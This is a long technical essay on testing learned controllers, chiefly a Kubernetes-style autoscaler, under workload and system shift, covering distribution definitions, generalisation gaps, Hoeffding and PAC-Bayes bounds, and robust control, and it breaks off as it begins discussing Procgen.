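# In-distribution and out-of-distribution testing of learned controllers under changing workloads

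## What a workload distribution is, and when a test falls outside it

A learned controller is a rule, fitted by training or automated search, that makes repeated decisions for a running system, such as how many servers to keep on, which job to start next, or what video quality to send. Engineers usually train the controller on recorded or simulated demand, then test it on new demand. If the new demand comes from the same source as the training demand and the system has not changed, the test is in-distribution. If either the source or the system has changed, the test is out-of-distribution. The two kinds of test support different claims, but reports often don't make the difference clear. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, observe that researchers often describe a method as robust to "distributional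 shift" after testing only a few specific changes.

### An autoscaler as the running example

An autoscaler adds and removes copies of a web service, called replicas, as traffic rises and falls. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) simulates one modelled on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running services on clusters of machines. Every 15 seconds the controller reads the state, which consists of six numbers: processor utilisation, memory use, request rate, the latency that 95% of requests stay under, the error rate and the current number of replicas, which can range from 1 to 10. It then picks one of five actions, from removing two replicas to adding two. The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action.

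Each step earns a reward. Before rescaling, it is

$$r_t = -(0.01 \times \text{replicas}_t + \text{miss}_t)$$

where miss is 1 if the service broke its target in that step (latency under 500 milliseconds, errors under 5%) and 0 otherwise. One miss therefore costs as much as ten replicas running for ten steps. An episode lasts 240 steps, or one simulated hour, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and error guided by reward, adjusts the policy to raise the expected return.

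The natural baseline for a learned controller to beat is the untrained rule that Kubernetes applies. It multiplies the current number of replicas by processor utilisation divided by a target of 70%, and rounds up. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Incentives and Evidence in Learned Service Orchestration*, describe production control in general as reactive and hand-tuned in this way.

### Demand as an input from outside

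The autoscaler decides how many replicas run. It does not decide how many people visit the site. Mao, Bojja Venkatakrishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Variance Reduction for Reinforcement Learning in Input-Driven Environments*, built that asymmetry into the mathematics. The standard model of sequential decisions, the Markov decision process, has a single rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and action. An input-driven Markov decision process has two:

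$$s_{t+1} \sim P_s(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, z_t), \qquad z_{t+1} \sim P_z(\cdot \mid z_0, \dots, z_t)$$

Here *s* is the state of the system, *a* is the action and *z* is the input from outside. The action appears only in the first rule. For the autoscaler, *z* could be the number of requests that arrive in each 15-second step. The whole sequence of inputs is one workload instance. The workload distribution is the random process that generates the sequence, which consists of *P_z* and the distribution of the first value.

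Mao and colleagues illustrate the model with two servers and a controller that sends each incoming job to one of them. Jobs arrive at random and a few are very large. If a burst of large jobs follows a good decision, the queues fill and the return is poor anyway. Mao and colleagues were concerned with how this affects training, but it also affects testing, because a controller's score on a single trace depends largely on the trace. Comparing two controllers therefore requires running both on the same large set of traces. Mao and colleagues plotted their learning curves on 100 test episodes with unseen input sequences.

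The independence of input and action also makes testing easier. Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2023), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, study the narrower case in which the system's own rules are known and only the future inputs are uncertain. Their main example is a cloud operator who places virtual machines on physical ones. Where the operator places a machine today has no direct effect on tomorrow's requests. Under these assumptions, an operator can record a trace once, replay it against any policy and compute the return that policy would have had. Averaging over held-out traces then estimates the expected return, much as held-out images are used to estimate a classifier's accuracy. More recently, Maran, Salaorni and Restelli (2026), in *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics*, prove learning guarantees for systems with inputs that actions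 don't affect, and *Learning Advantage Function Surrogates via Convex Conjugate Matching* (2026) uses stored historical traces to evaluate its objectives.

Sinclair and colleagues call the workload's independence from the controller's actions a first-order approximation, but it is a poor one for some systems. For example, a visitor who waits for a slow page before clicking on the next link sends fewer requests when the autoscaler performs badly. Schroeder, Wierman and Harchol-Balter (2006), in *Open Versus Closed*, distinguish open workloads, in which requests arrive regardless of what the system has finished, from closed ones, in which a fixed set of users each wait for a reply before sending the next request. At the same load, mean response time in the open model can be ten or more times that in the closed model. Most of the web workload generators in their survey were closed, and for many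 it was hard to find out which model they used.

Real websites fall between the open and closed models. In the partly open model of Schroeder and colleagues, visitors arrive from outside, and after each reply a visitor makes another request with probability *p*, for an average of 1/(1 − *p*) requests per visit. This suggests fixing the autoscaler problem by treating visitor arrivals as the workload and visitors' further requests as part of the system, where the controller's actions may affect them.

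In video streaming, a controller chooses the quality of each few seconds of video, and simulators commonly replay the download speeds from past sessions. The controller does not affect the capacity of the network path, but the speed achieved depends partly on how much data the old controller requested. Alomar, Hamadanian and colleagues (2022), in *CausalSim*, checked this on data from Puffer, a streaming service that assigns its users to controllers at random. Random assignment should make the network paths alike across groups, yet the achieved speeds differed. A simulator that replayed the speeds unchanged predicted that a retuned controller would stall 1.34 times as often as a rival, but in live use it stalled less than the rival, at 0.7 times the rate. Stored traces can therefore depend on which controller was running when engineers recorded them, and testing on held-out traces from the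 same log does not remove that dependence.

### Contexts and the generalisation gap

An input-driven process describes one source of demand and one system, but comparing tests requires describing several of each. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses the contextual Markov decision process, which adds a context *c* to the state. The context stays fixed within an episode and may change between episodes. It selects which version of the environment the controller faces. Versions can differ in starting state, dynamics, observations and reward, but not in the available actions. The context set *C* contains all the versions under consideration, and the context distribution *p(c)* gives their probabilities.

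A standard example is Procgen, a suite of video games with automatically generated levels. The context is the seed number used to generate a level. Researchers train on 200 fixed seeds and test on the full range. For the autoscaler, the context could be the traffic generator, its settings and the type of processor.

The expected return of a policy π is an average over contexts, and the generalisation gap is a difference of two such averages:

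$$R(\pi, M) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\left[R(\pi, M_c)\right]$$

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, M|_{C_{train}}) - R(\pi, M|_{C_{test}})$$

A positive gap means that the policy did worse on the test contexts than on the training contexts. Kirk and colleagues recommend test performance as the main measure and the gap as a supplement, because a policy that acts at random probably has a gap of zero, and the size of the gap means little if rewards are not comparable between training and test.

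The same formula applies whether or not the test contexts come from the training distribution, so a gap is hard to interpret without a description of those contexts. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) sensibly uses 20 contexts for training, 20 for an in-range test and 20 for an out-of-range test, and reports a separate average for each set. It also matters whether the controller receives the context as an input. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes context-oblivious policies, which receive only the state, from context-aware policies, which receive the state and the context. An autoscaler that receives the processor type as an input faces a different problem from one that has to infer it from utilisation readings.

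For the autoscaler, it is clearer to follow Kirk and colleagues and treat the generator and its settings as part of the context, and each trace as a random draw within it. A thousand traces from one generator are then a thousand workload instances in a single context. One could also count each trace as its own context, since a random seed determines it, but Kirk and colleagues don't do this for ordinary randomness.

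### What a usable definition has to state

"Web traffic" is not a distribution. To see how much a loose description leaves out, it helps to look at real demand. Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ServeGen*, analysed 3.54 billion requests to 12 AI models on Alibaba's cloud over four months. Their findings, together with the autoscaler studies, suggest that a definition needs at least these entries:

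- The population or generator that the instances come from. For one of the Alibaba models, 29 of 2,412 clients sent 90% of the requests. If a few of them leave, the workload is a different one, even though the service and its name stay the same.
- The unit of sampling, which might be a request, an hour of traffic, a day or a customer. For one autoscaler, Khilji and colleagues cut 30 non-overlapping windows from one official workload. Such windows capture variation within that workload and carry no information about any other.
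- The time span. Requests to the largest Alibaba model came in bursts on Monday and Tuesday and had settled down by Thursday. For some models the average length of a request changed by a factor of up to 1.63 within a day.
- The load range. The training generator of Zhang and colleagues, a random walk, produces between 30 and 250 requests a minute. Their bursty generator goes up to 300, beyond anything in training.
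- Dependence between arrivals, because the same requests in a different order are a different workload. Two of Zhang and colleagues' generators cover almost the same range: a steady ramp from 50 to 250 requests a minute and a sudden jump from 80 to 240 and back. A policy trained on the random walk with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, never broke the service target on the ramp. On the jump it averaged 19.1 violations, with a wide spread across training runs.
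- Whatever stays fixed in the system: hardware, software version, replica limits, the delay on measurements and the reward.

Dependence is probably the easiest entry to get wrong. Engineers often describe arrivals as a Poisson process, in which each request comes independently of the others. Xiang and colleagues found that arrivals were often burstier than that, and that no single family of distributions fitted best for every model. They also scaled up a set of multi-turn conversations in two ways, with the same number of requests each time. Compressing all the gaps between requests made the workload highly bursty, while compressing only the gaps between conversations, and keeping the natural pauses within them, made it steadier than the original.

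Xiang and colleagues showed that two synthetic workloads can match the overall statistics of a real one and still lead to different provisioning decisions. The simpler workload resampled the traffic as a whole, and the other rebuilt it client by client. At one latency target, the real traffic needed 24 server instances. Provisioning with the simpler workload gave 12, and provisioning with the client-level one gave 25. Khilji and colleagues note that orchestration benchmarks tend to use the simpler kind, with Poisson arrivals and exponential service times. A controller trained on such traffic would face a workload shift as soon as it was deployed, even if the average rate were exactly right.

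### Four tests of one autoscaler

Suppose engineers train the autoscaler on 200 one-hour traces from the random-walk generator, all on one type of processor. They could then run the following tests.

| Test traffic | Processor | Kind of test | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 200 training traces | Same | Training score | The training worked, though a policy that had memorised the trace would also do well |
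| A new trace from the random-walk generator | Same | In-distribution | The controller can handle further traffic of this kind |
| A trace from the bursty generator | Same | Out-of-distribution, by workload shift | The controller can handle this pattern of bursts |
| The same random-walk traces | Different | Out-of-distribution, by system shift | The controller can handle this change of machine |

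Mao and colleagues use separate notation for workload shift and system shift. In a workload shift, *P_z*, the process that generates demand, changes while *P_s*, the way the system responds, stays the same; a system shift is the reverse. Wibowo and colleagues divide a single step of interaction into five components that can each change, and they stress that success under one change does not establish robustness under another.

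In the simulator of Zhang and colleagues, processor utilisation in percent equals 5 plus 0.7 times the number of requests per minute per replica, so 100 requests per replica give a reading of 75%. If the processor were twice as fast, 0.7 would become 0.35 and the same traffic would give a reading of 40%. A policy that had learned to add a replica whenever the request rate passed 90 per replica would then add replicas it did not need, while a policy that had learned to react to utilisation would adjust without retraining. The random-walk test on the old processor cannot distinguish these policies, even with more traces from any generator, because request rate and utilisation always move together on that processor.

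Some changes could be classed as changes to either the workload or the system. Khilji and colleagues include a test in which service times switch from an exponential distribution to one with a much heavier tail, and they class it as a change of workload. But the time a request takes depends both on what the user asked for and on how fast the server works. The heavier tail could arise because users have started to send heavier requests, which is a workload change, or because the servers have developed occasional long stalls, which is a system change. The recorded service times might look identical in both cases, so the definition has to specify in advance whether they belong to the workload or the system.

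### The label follows the definition

Whether a trace is out-of-distribution depends on the workload distribution the controller was trained on, not on the trace alone. Suppose the engineers redefine the workload distribution as "pick one of six generators at random, then draw a trace from it", and train on draws from that mixture. A new bursty trace, like the one in the table, is then an in-distribution test. If they redefine the distribution without retraining, a bursty trace is still out-of-distribution for a controller trained only on random walks.

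*Beyond Specialization* (2026) tests robot navigation policies on several map generators. The policy trained only on sparse maps collided in 96.7% of its runs in mazes, which were out-of-distribution for it. The same mazes were in-distribution for a policy trained on the generators combined, and that policy's mean success rate across the generators was 91.5%.

The same test on the same training data can be in-distribution or out-of-distribution, depending on how the workload distribution is defined. Suppose a cloud provider picks 40 customers at random, trains an autoscaler on their traffic and tests it on a 41st. If the stated distribution is "traffic of these 40 customers", the test is out-of-distribution. If it is "traffic of our customers", the 41st is one more random draw and the test is in-distribution. Both definitions are legitimate, but the first supports a claim about one new customer,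 while the second can support a claim about all the provider's customers if enough of them are held out for testing.

One task in *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts for prediction models, is to complete program code. Code repositories were split at random, with more than 5,300 in the training set and others in the test set. *WILDS* reports the test repositories as out-of-distribution, though it also describes training and test repositories as roughly interchangeable. Accuracy was 75.4% on held-out code from the training distribution and 67.9% on the new repositories, a gap of 7.5 points that would be the same if the second test were called in-distribution.

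When a distribution is defined widely, a good average can conceal failures on a rare kind of workload. If one trace in 50 contains a sudden crowd, a controller that fails on all of those traces and succeeds on all the others still has a 98% success rate. An operator who cares mostly about sudden crowds should define a distribution made up only of traces that contain them.

### Separating the shift from the difficulty

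The generalisation gap is a controller's score on the old workload minus its score on the new one. The two workloads must be equally hard for this gap to measure how much the shift itself lowers performance.

They rarely are. PPO, trained by Zhang and colleagues on the random walk, averaged 12.6 violations there and none at all on the constant, periodic and ramp workloads. Measured by violations, the policy did better away from home than at home. The more likely explanation is that those workloads are easy, since the untrained Kubernetes rule also had no violations on them. (For the worst agents the reported counts exceed 240, the number of steps in an episode, so the figures are safer as comparisons than as literal counts.)

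An untrained rule gives only a rough measure of a workload's difficulty. From the random walk to the bursty workload, violations rose from 10.8 to 30.0 under the Kubernetes rule but fell from 115.7 to 33.4 under a policy that picks its actions at random. The bursty workload was therefore harder for the Kubernetes rule and easier for the random policy, because difficulty depends on how a policy handles the workload.

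A better comparison is with a matched reference policy, which is trained on the target workload with the same algorithm and training budget and scored on the same test traces. *WILDS* argues for this kind of comparison using photographs of wheat. A model trained on European fields may do badly on North American ones because they look different, or because the plants grow more densely in some regions and are harder for any model to count. A second model trained on North American fields helps to tell these explanations apart.

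Write *A* for the training workload and *B* for the new one, π_A and π_B for the policies trained on each, and *J* for the average score on the workload in the subscript. Then

$$J_A(\pi_A) - J_B(\pi_A) = [J_A(\pi_A) - J_B(\pi_B)] + [J_B(\pi_B) - J_B(\pi_A)]$$

The left side is the raw drop in performance. The first bracket compares two policies, each on the workload it was trained on, so it measures the difference in difficulty between the workloads. The second compares two policies on the same traces, so it measures the performance lost to the shift.

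The following numbers are invented. They give the percentage of steps in which the autoscaler meets its latency target.

| | Daytime traffic | Bursty traffic | Night traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy trained on daytime traffic | 96 | 84 | 97 |
| Matched reference, trained on the traffic in that column | 96 | 88 | 99 |
| Raw drop from daytime | 0 | 12 | −1 |
| Cost of the shift | 0 | 4 | 2 |

On bursty traffic, the raw score drops by 12 points, 8 because the traffic is more difficult and 4 because of the shift. The raw score is more misleading on night traffic, where it rises by 1 point. A reader would conclude that the controller had lost nothing, but training on night traffic would have raised the score by another 2 points.

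Comparing the daytime policy with the Kubernetes rule shows which one an operator would do better to run, whatever share of the 12 points came from the shift. If the rule scored 86 on the bursty traces, it would be the better choice, but if it scored 70, the daytime policy would be. A careful test reports both this comparison and the effect of the shift.

A badly trained matched reference makes the shift look less harmful than it is, or even beneficial, so the reference needs as many training runs and as much tuning as the policy under test. It also needs data from the target distribution. *WILDS* never had enough to train on that distribution alone, so where possible it used a mixture of old and new data, which may understate what a dedicated model would achieve. This problem is easier to avoid with simulated traffic, because a generator can produce as many traces as researchers need. Even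 so, Zhang and colleagues trained every agent on the random walk. PPO had 13.7 violations on bursty traffic and 12.6 on the random walk, but without an agent trained on bursts, we can't tell how much of that difference is due to the shift, or how much of the shift's effect it hides.

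## What theory guarantees for held-out workloads, and what it loses under shift

An in-distribution test measures average performance over perhaps a hundred workload instances, but the operator cares about the average over the whole workload distribution. Theory is good at bounding the difference between these averages and much worse at bounding performance when the distribution changes. A single-server queue shows why.

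### The margin of error on a held-out score

Suppose engineers finish training the autoscaler, freeze the policy and run it on *n* new traces. Each trace yields a score between 0 and 1, such as the share of steps in which the service met its target. Write *Ĵ* for the average of these scores and *J* for the expected score over the distribution. If the traces are independent draws from that distribution, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average is far off:

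$$P\left(|\hat{J} - J| \ge t\right) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

Setting the right side to 5% and solving for *t* gives a 95% margin of √(ln 40 / (2*n*)), which is about 0.136 for 100 traces. If the autoscaler scores 0.96 on 100 held-out traces, its expected score is at least 0.82 with 95% confidence. Halving the margin takes four times as many traces, and a margin of 0.01 takes about 18,400.

The inequality uses only the scores, so a neural network with millions of weights gets the same margin as the Kubernetes rule. The margin is also conservative, because it must cover the noisiest possible scores, an even mix of 0s and 1s. If each trace is scored pass or fail and the controller passes all 100, an exact binomial calculation puts the failure rate below 3% with 95% confidence.

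Engineers also have to choose the policy without looking at the test traces. If they try 20 policies on the same 100 traces and report the best one, the margin has to hold for all 20 at once, which widens it to 0.183.

### Counting independent instances

The *n* in the formula counts independent draws, which are easy to overcount. Sinclair and colleagues took a one-month trace of virtual-machine requests from Microsoft's Azure cloud, trained on the first half, and scored each policy on 50 one-day traces sampled from the second half. Half a month has only about 15 days, so the 50 traces must overlap. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin would be 0.19 with 50 independent traces and 0.35 with 15. Even 15 is probably too high a count, since consecutive days share many of the same customers.

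Their theory correctly treats each trace, rather than each request, as an independent sample. In their bound on how far a learned policy falls short of the best one, the sampling error per time step shrinks with more independent traces but not with longer ones. The bound allows requests within a trace to depend on each other in any way.

If engineers cut ten windows from each of ten days, the safe approach is to average the windows within each day and set *n* to 10, for a margin of 0.43. This may be too strict if windows from the same day differ a lot. Suppose the scores of any two windows from one day have correlation ρ, and there are *m* windows per day. The average of all *n* windows is then as variable as an average of

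$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent windows. With ρ at 0.5, the 100 windows are worth about 18.

The right unit also depends on the claim. Sinclair and colleagues replayed requests from five cloud clusters over 44 days and compared their learned policy with the packing rule used in production. The policy saved an average of 3.20 physical machines in one cluster and 0.02 in another. The 44 days matter for a claim about further days in these five clusters, but for a claim about a sixth cluster, *n* is 5, however many days the replay covers. Similarly, 100 runs on one server measure the noise between runs on that server, but for a claim about the whole fleet, *n* is 1, because a fault such as an overheating processor could slow all 100 runs.

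### How much a shift can change the score

Now suppose a workload shift changes the distribution from *P* to *Q* and the policy stays the same. Write *s*(*z*) for the policy's expected score on trace *z*. The change in the mean score is

$$|J_P - J_Q| = \left|\int s(z)\,\big(p(z) - q(z)\big)\,dz\right| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that *P* and *Q* give to any one event. The worst case is a policy that scores 1 on every trace that is more likely under *P* and 0 on all the others. The score then changes by exactly the total variation distance, and no policy with scores between 0 and 1 can do worse than that.

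The bound can be added to Hoeffding's. If the autoscaler scored 0.96 on 100 traces and the new distribution is at a distance of 0.05, its expected score on the new traffic is at least 0.96 − 0.136 − 0.05, or about 0.77. This guarantee would be useful if distances between real workloads were that small.

They often aren't, even for changes that look modest. Consider an autoscaler that always keeps one replica running, and model it as an M/M/1 queue. Requests arrive independently at an average rate λ, and a single server handles them one at a time. Service times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. In the long run, the mean time a request spends in the system, including the wait, is

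$$\frac{1}{1 - \lambda}$$

This delay is 5 service times at an arrival rate of 0.8 and 20 at 0.95, so a 19% increase in arrivals quadruples it.

The change in arrival rate has little effect on the distribution of a single gap between arrivals. The two densities cross at a gap of about 1.15. A longer gap has probability 0.400 at the lower rate and 0.337 at the higher one, so the total variation distance is only 0.063. But the score depends on a whole trace, and these small differences accumulate over its gaps.

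*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) bounds the distance between whole traces of independent steps using the distances at each step. The whole-trace distance is at most the sum of the step distances, but that sum passes 1, the largest possible distance, after only 16 gaps. The distance is also at least about 0.18 times the square root of the sum of the squared step distances, or about 0.18 if that root exceeds 1. For 1,000 gaps, the distance is between about 0.18 and 1. Kontorovich proves that any estimate built from the step distances alone must leave a range like this, and that the ratio of its upper end to its lower end can grow like √*n* for *n* steps.

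Using more information about the two distributions narrows the range. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, state a classical pair of bounds for *n* independent steps:

$$1 - e^{-na} \le \mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-2na}}, \qquad a = -\ln \int \sqrt{p(x)\,q(x)}\,dx$$

Here *p* and *q* are the densities of a single gap, and *a* is about 0.0037 for the queue. The distance between traces is therefore between 0.31 and 0.72 for 100 gaps and at least 0.975 for 1,000. For 1,000 gaps, the bound gives no useful guarantee because it allows the score to fall from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

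A distance near 1 means that an observer who sees a full trace can almost always tell which process produced it, but it doesn't mean that the controller will fail. If the arrival rate fell from 0.8 to 0.65, the distance per gap would be slightly larger, at 0.076, but the mean delay would drop from 5 to about 2.9. An operator wants to know how harmful a change is, but total variation measures only how distinguishable the two workloads are.

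Some shifts stay small even over long traces. Suppose 90% of training traces have an arrival rate of 0.8 and 10% have a rate of 0.95, and the new distribution changes those shares to 70% and 30%. Only the weights have changed, so the distance between the distributions is at most 0.2 for traces of any length. The bound is useful here because training already included the heavy traffic.

### Delay has no upper limit

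Both bounds require scores with a known range, but the delay in this queue has no upper limit, because the time a request spends in the system follows an exponential distribution in the long run. A few very long delays can change the mean, and a finite test may contain none of them. Network data with heavier tails make the problem worse.

The usual remedy is to score something bounded, such as the share of requests that miss a deadline. With a deadline of 15 service times, 5% of requests miss it at an arrival rate of 0.8 and 47% at 0.95. This difference of 0.42 is nearly seven times the distance between single gaps, which confirms that the bound has to use whole traces. Capping the score also discards information, because a request that takes 16 service times counts the same as one that takes 1,600.

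### Familiar traffic, unfamiliar states

A controller can also cause shift itself. Suppose engineers train an autoscaler on logs from the Kubernetes rule, which steers utilisation towards 70%. The logs will contain few moments with utilisation at 95% and a long backlog. If the new policy is slightly slower to add replicas, ordinary traffic can push the system into those states. The policy has little training data there and may choose badly, which lengthens the backlog and moves the system even further from the states in the logs.

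Hoeffding's inequality still applies when a controller's actions affect the states it sees later, provided the test runs the controller on complete held-out traces, because the scores then include the effects of its own mistakes. It does not guarantee performance if a simpler test only compares the policy's choices with good choices in logged states. A policy could match 99% of those choices and still perform badly once its own actions determine which states it reaches.

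One remedy is to train on the states the new policy reaches. Sinclair and colleagues do this by running the current policy through a recorded trace and, at each step, valuing every possible action with an optimiser that can see the rest of the trace.

Another is to keep the controller near its training data. Kang (2022), in *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift*, argues that it is not enough to rule out actions that lead to a rare state at the next step. A drone that checks only one step ahead will fly straight until the tree is right in front of it, when it is too late to turn. Kang's Lyapunov density model looks further ahead. It starts with *G*(*s*, *a*) = −log *P*(*s*, *a*), which is high for combinations of state and action that are rare in the training data, and then repeats the update

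$$G(s,a) \leftarrow \max\left\{-\log P(s,a),\; \min_{a'} G\big(f(s,a), a'\big)\right\}$$

where *f* gives the next state. Once the values settle, *G* measures how far into rare territory the system must go at some point, even if every later action is the best available. The controller may take only actions for which *G* is below a chosen limit.

This keeps the controller in well-covered states for the whole run if the data distribution and the system are known exactly. The guarantee is weaker when *G* is learned. Too much caution also hurts performance. In Kang's tests on a simulated hopping robot, a loose limit let the robot fall over, and a very strict one left it standing still.

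### PAC-Bayes control

Hoeffding's margin requires test traces that were not used in training. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") gives a guarantee from the training instances themselves. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applied the theory to robot controllers by treating each environment as one data point and a complete run in that environment as one prediction.

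Engineers first choose a prior *P*₀, a probability distribution over policies, without looking at the data. They then train on *N* environments and end up with a new distribution over policies, *P*, from which they draw the policy they will run. If the environments are independent draws from one distribution and costs lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

$$C_{\text{true}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{D(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

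The term *D*(*P*‖*P*₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far training moved the distribution from the prior. The bound increases with this divergence. With 50 candidate policies and equal prior weights, moving all the weight to one policy makes the divergence ln 50, or about 3.9. Training searches for the distribution that minimises the whole right side of the bound, not just the training cost.

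In one experiment, Majumdar and colleagues simulated a vehicle that drove at a fixed speed through 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders and steered using 20 distance readings. The cost was 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. They chose among 50 steering rules, with δ set to 0.01, and estimated the true cost on 100,000 new environments.

| Training environments | Guaranteed collision rate, at most | Estimated true rate |
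|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

These figures come from a tighter version of the bound. (At *N* = 100, the square-root term alone would be at least 0.195.) The extra data hardly improved the driving, but they brought the guarantee much closer to the true collision rate. A more flexible controller with ten adjustable parameters, trained on 100 environments, had a slightly lower true collision rate, about 7.5%, but a looser guarantee of 22.4%.

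Majumdar and colleagues also flew a small drone through real obstacle courses. The guarantee from 1,000 simulated environments was a success rate of at least 88.6%, and the drone succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. The result is encouraging, but the theorem does not extend from simulated flights to real ones, and with 20 trials the Hoeffding margin on the measured success rate is 0.30.

Later work extends the method to neural controllers with built-in stability (*PAC-Bayesian Optimal Control with Stability and Generalization Guarantees*, 2025) and to reinforcement learning (*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies*, 2025). Both papers favour priors that use some data, because a prior closer to good policies makes the divergence smaller. A review, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning* (2026), describes PAC-Bayes bounds as tools for both certifying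 and training policies, and presents the typical bound with a bounded loss. For an autoscaler, the guarantee would apply to new traces from the generator used in training, but would no longer hold if the generator changed.

### Guarantees over a declared set

A robust formulation includes the shift in the problem. Engineers declare a set of conditions and choose the policy whose worst result within that set is best. In a distributionally robust formulation, the set contains probability distributions:

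$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[\text{cost}(\pi, z)\right]$$

The set 𝒰 usually contains every distribution within some distance of the training distribution. The guarantee holds for all of them, including ones that never occur, and preparing for those can make the controller perform worse on ordinary workloads.

This cost is easy to calculate for the queue. Suppose the operator can choose the server's speed μ, capacity costs 25 per unit of speed, and mean delay costs 1 per unit of time. The total cost is then 25μ + 1/(μ − λ), where λ is the arrival rate. At λ = 0.8, the best speed is 1. If the declared set is every rate from 0.8 to 0.95, the worst case is 0.95, for which the best speed is 1.15.

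| Server speed | Cost at arrival rate 0.8 | Cost at arrival rate 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, best for a rate of 0.8 | 30.0 | 45.0 |
| 1.15, best for the worst case | 31.6 | 33.8 |

The robust choice has a 5% higher cost on ordinary traffic and a 25% lower cost on heavy traffic. In this example, its average cost is lower only if traffic is heavy more than one eighth of the time. It also fails outside the declared set. At an arrival rate of 1.2, requests arrive more quickly than even the faster server can handle, so the queue grows without limit.

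Majumdar and colleagues built a robust version of their bound that holds for every test distribution within a chosen Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training distribution. They set that divergence to 0.0819, trained on environments with mostly smaller obstacles, and tested on ones whose average radius was 0.11 metres larger. With 5,000 training environments, the robust policy had a guaranteed collision rate of at most 19.7% on the larger obstacles and an estimated true rate of 8.2%. A matched reference, trained on the larger obstacles, had a guarantee of 11.0% and a true rate of 7.9%. The robust policy therefore performed about as well as the reference, but its guarantee was looser. The comparison does not include the robust policy's collision rate on the original obstacles, so it does not show whether robustness worsened ordinary performance.

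The divergence in this experiment is small largely because all the obstacles in an environment shared one radius, so the shift affected only one number per environment. In the queue, the shift affects every gap between arrivals, and Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up over independent steps. Raising the rate from 0.8 to 0.95 adds about 0.014 per gap, so the total would pass 0.0819 after six arrivals.

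Herceg and Antunes (2026), in *Distributionally Robust PAC-Bayesian Control*, criticise the earlier robust bound because its penalty for shift is a constant that is the same for every policy. They measure shift by Wasserstein distance instead, which is the least average distance one has to move outcomes to turn one distribution into the other. For the gaps in the queue it is about 0.2 service times, the difference between their mean lengths. Their guarantee replaces the training cost of each controller *K* with

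$$\hat{R}(K) + \rho\,L(K)$$

and adds a PAC-Bayes complexity term. Here ρ is the largest shift the engineers want to allow, and *L*(*K*) is the most that the controller's cost can change per unit of change in the disturbances. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by choosing a less sensitive controller.

In a test on a simple simulated linear system over ten time steps, the average disturbance shifted by an amount within the allowed radius. The ordinary PAC-Bayes bound failed at every training-set size tested, because the actual cost exceeded it. The robust bound held, and the robust controller also had a lower cost on the shifted data.

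Herceg and Antunes's bound also doesn't require costs to have a maximum, so delay can be unlimited, but large costs must be at least as rare as they are under a bell curve. Exponential tails are too heavy for that, so the theorem doesn't cover even the simple M/M/1 queue, whose delays have such tails. Herceg and Antunes leave these costs to future work. An operator would also have to choose ρ, and cannot tell from old-workload data alone how far the next workload will move.

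### Why new contexts require assumptions

Kirk and colleagues argue that guarantees about learning are almost certainly impossible to prove if one assumes only that the problem is a contextual Markov decision process. They don't prove this, but they note that one can easily invent cases where nothing learned in the old contexts helps in a new one.

Suppose that adding replicas reduced latency in every context the autoscaler was trained on, and that it now meets two new contexts with identical first readings, both showing high latency. In one, the replicas are overloaded and adding more will help. In the other, the replicas are all waiting for a shared database, and each new replica slows it further. No policy can make the right first decision in both contexts unless something in its input distinguishes them. The training data fit both equally well, so more training traces would not show which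 one the autoscaler is facing. Kirk and colleagues make the related point that, across such a broad class of problems, a change in method that improves generalisation in some settings could harm it in others.

A guarantee therefore needs an extra assumption. Hoeffding's inequality and the basic PAC-Bayes bound rely on old and new instances coming from the same distribution. Robust methods instead assume a limit on the size of the shift. Kirk and colleagues also discuss assumptions about the structure of the environment. In a block Markov decision process, a small hidden state generates complicated observations, so a policy that responds only to the hidden state can ignore changes in irrelevant details. In a factored Markov decision process, each part of the state depends on only a few others, and a model can leave out the parts that don't matter. Kirk and colleagues complain that researchers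 often leave such assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to understand why a method generalises.

With the formula for the queue's delay, an engineer who has tested the system only at an arrival rate of 0.8 can still predict a mean delay of 20 service times at 0.95. That prediction relies on independent arrivals and exponential service times. If the extra requests come in bursts, the real delay will probably be longer.

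## What benchmarks show when one factor changes at a time

On a live service, traffic, software and hardware often change together, so a drop in performance has several possible causes. In games and simulated robotics, researchers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed. Their controllers do very different jobs from an autoscaler's, but their experiments give the clearest evidence on whether robustness to one kind of change carries over to another.

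### Procgen and the limits of random levels

Procgen, a suite of generated video games, became a standard test of generalisation after its release in 2019. In each of its 16 games, a seed determines a level's layout, appearance and starting positions. The usual set of 200 training levels is for easy mode, where agents train for 25 million steps, according to *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023). In hard mode, they train on 500 levels for 200 million steps.

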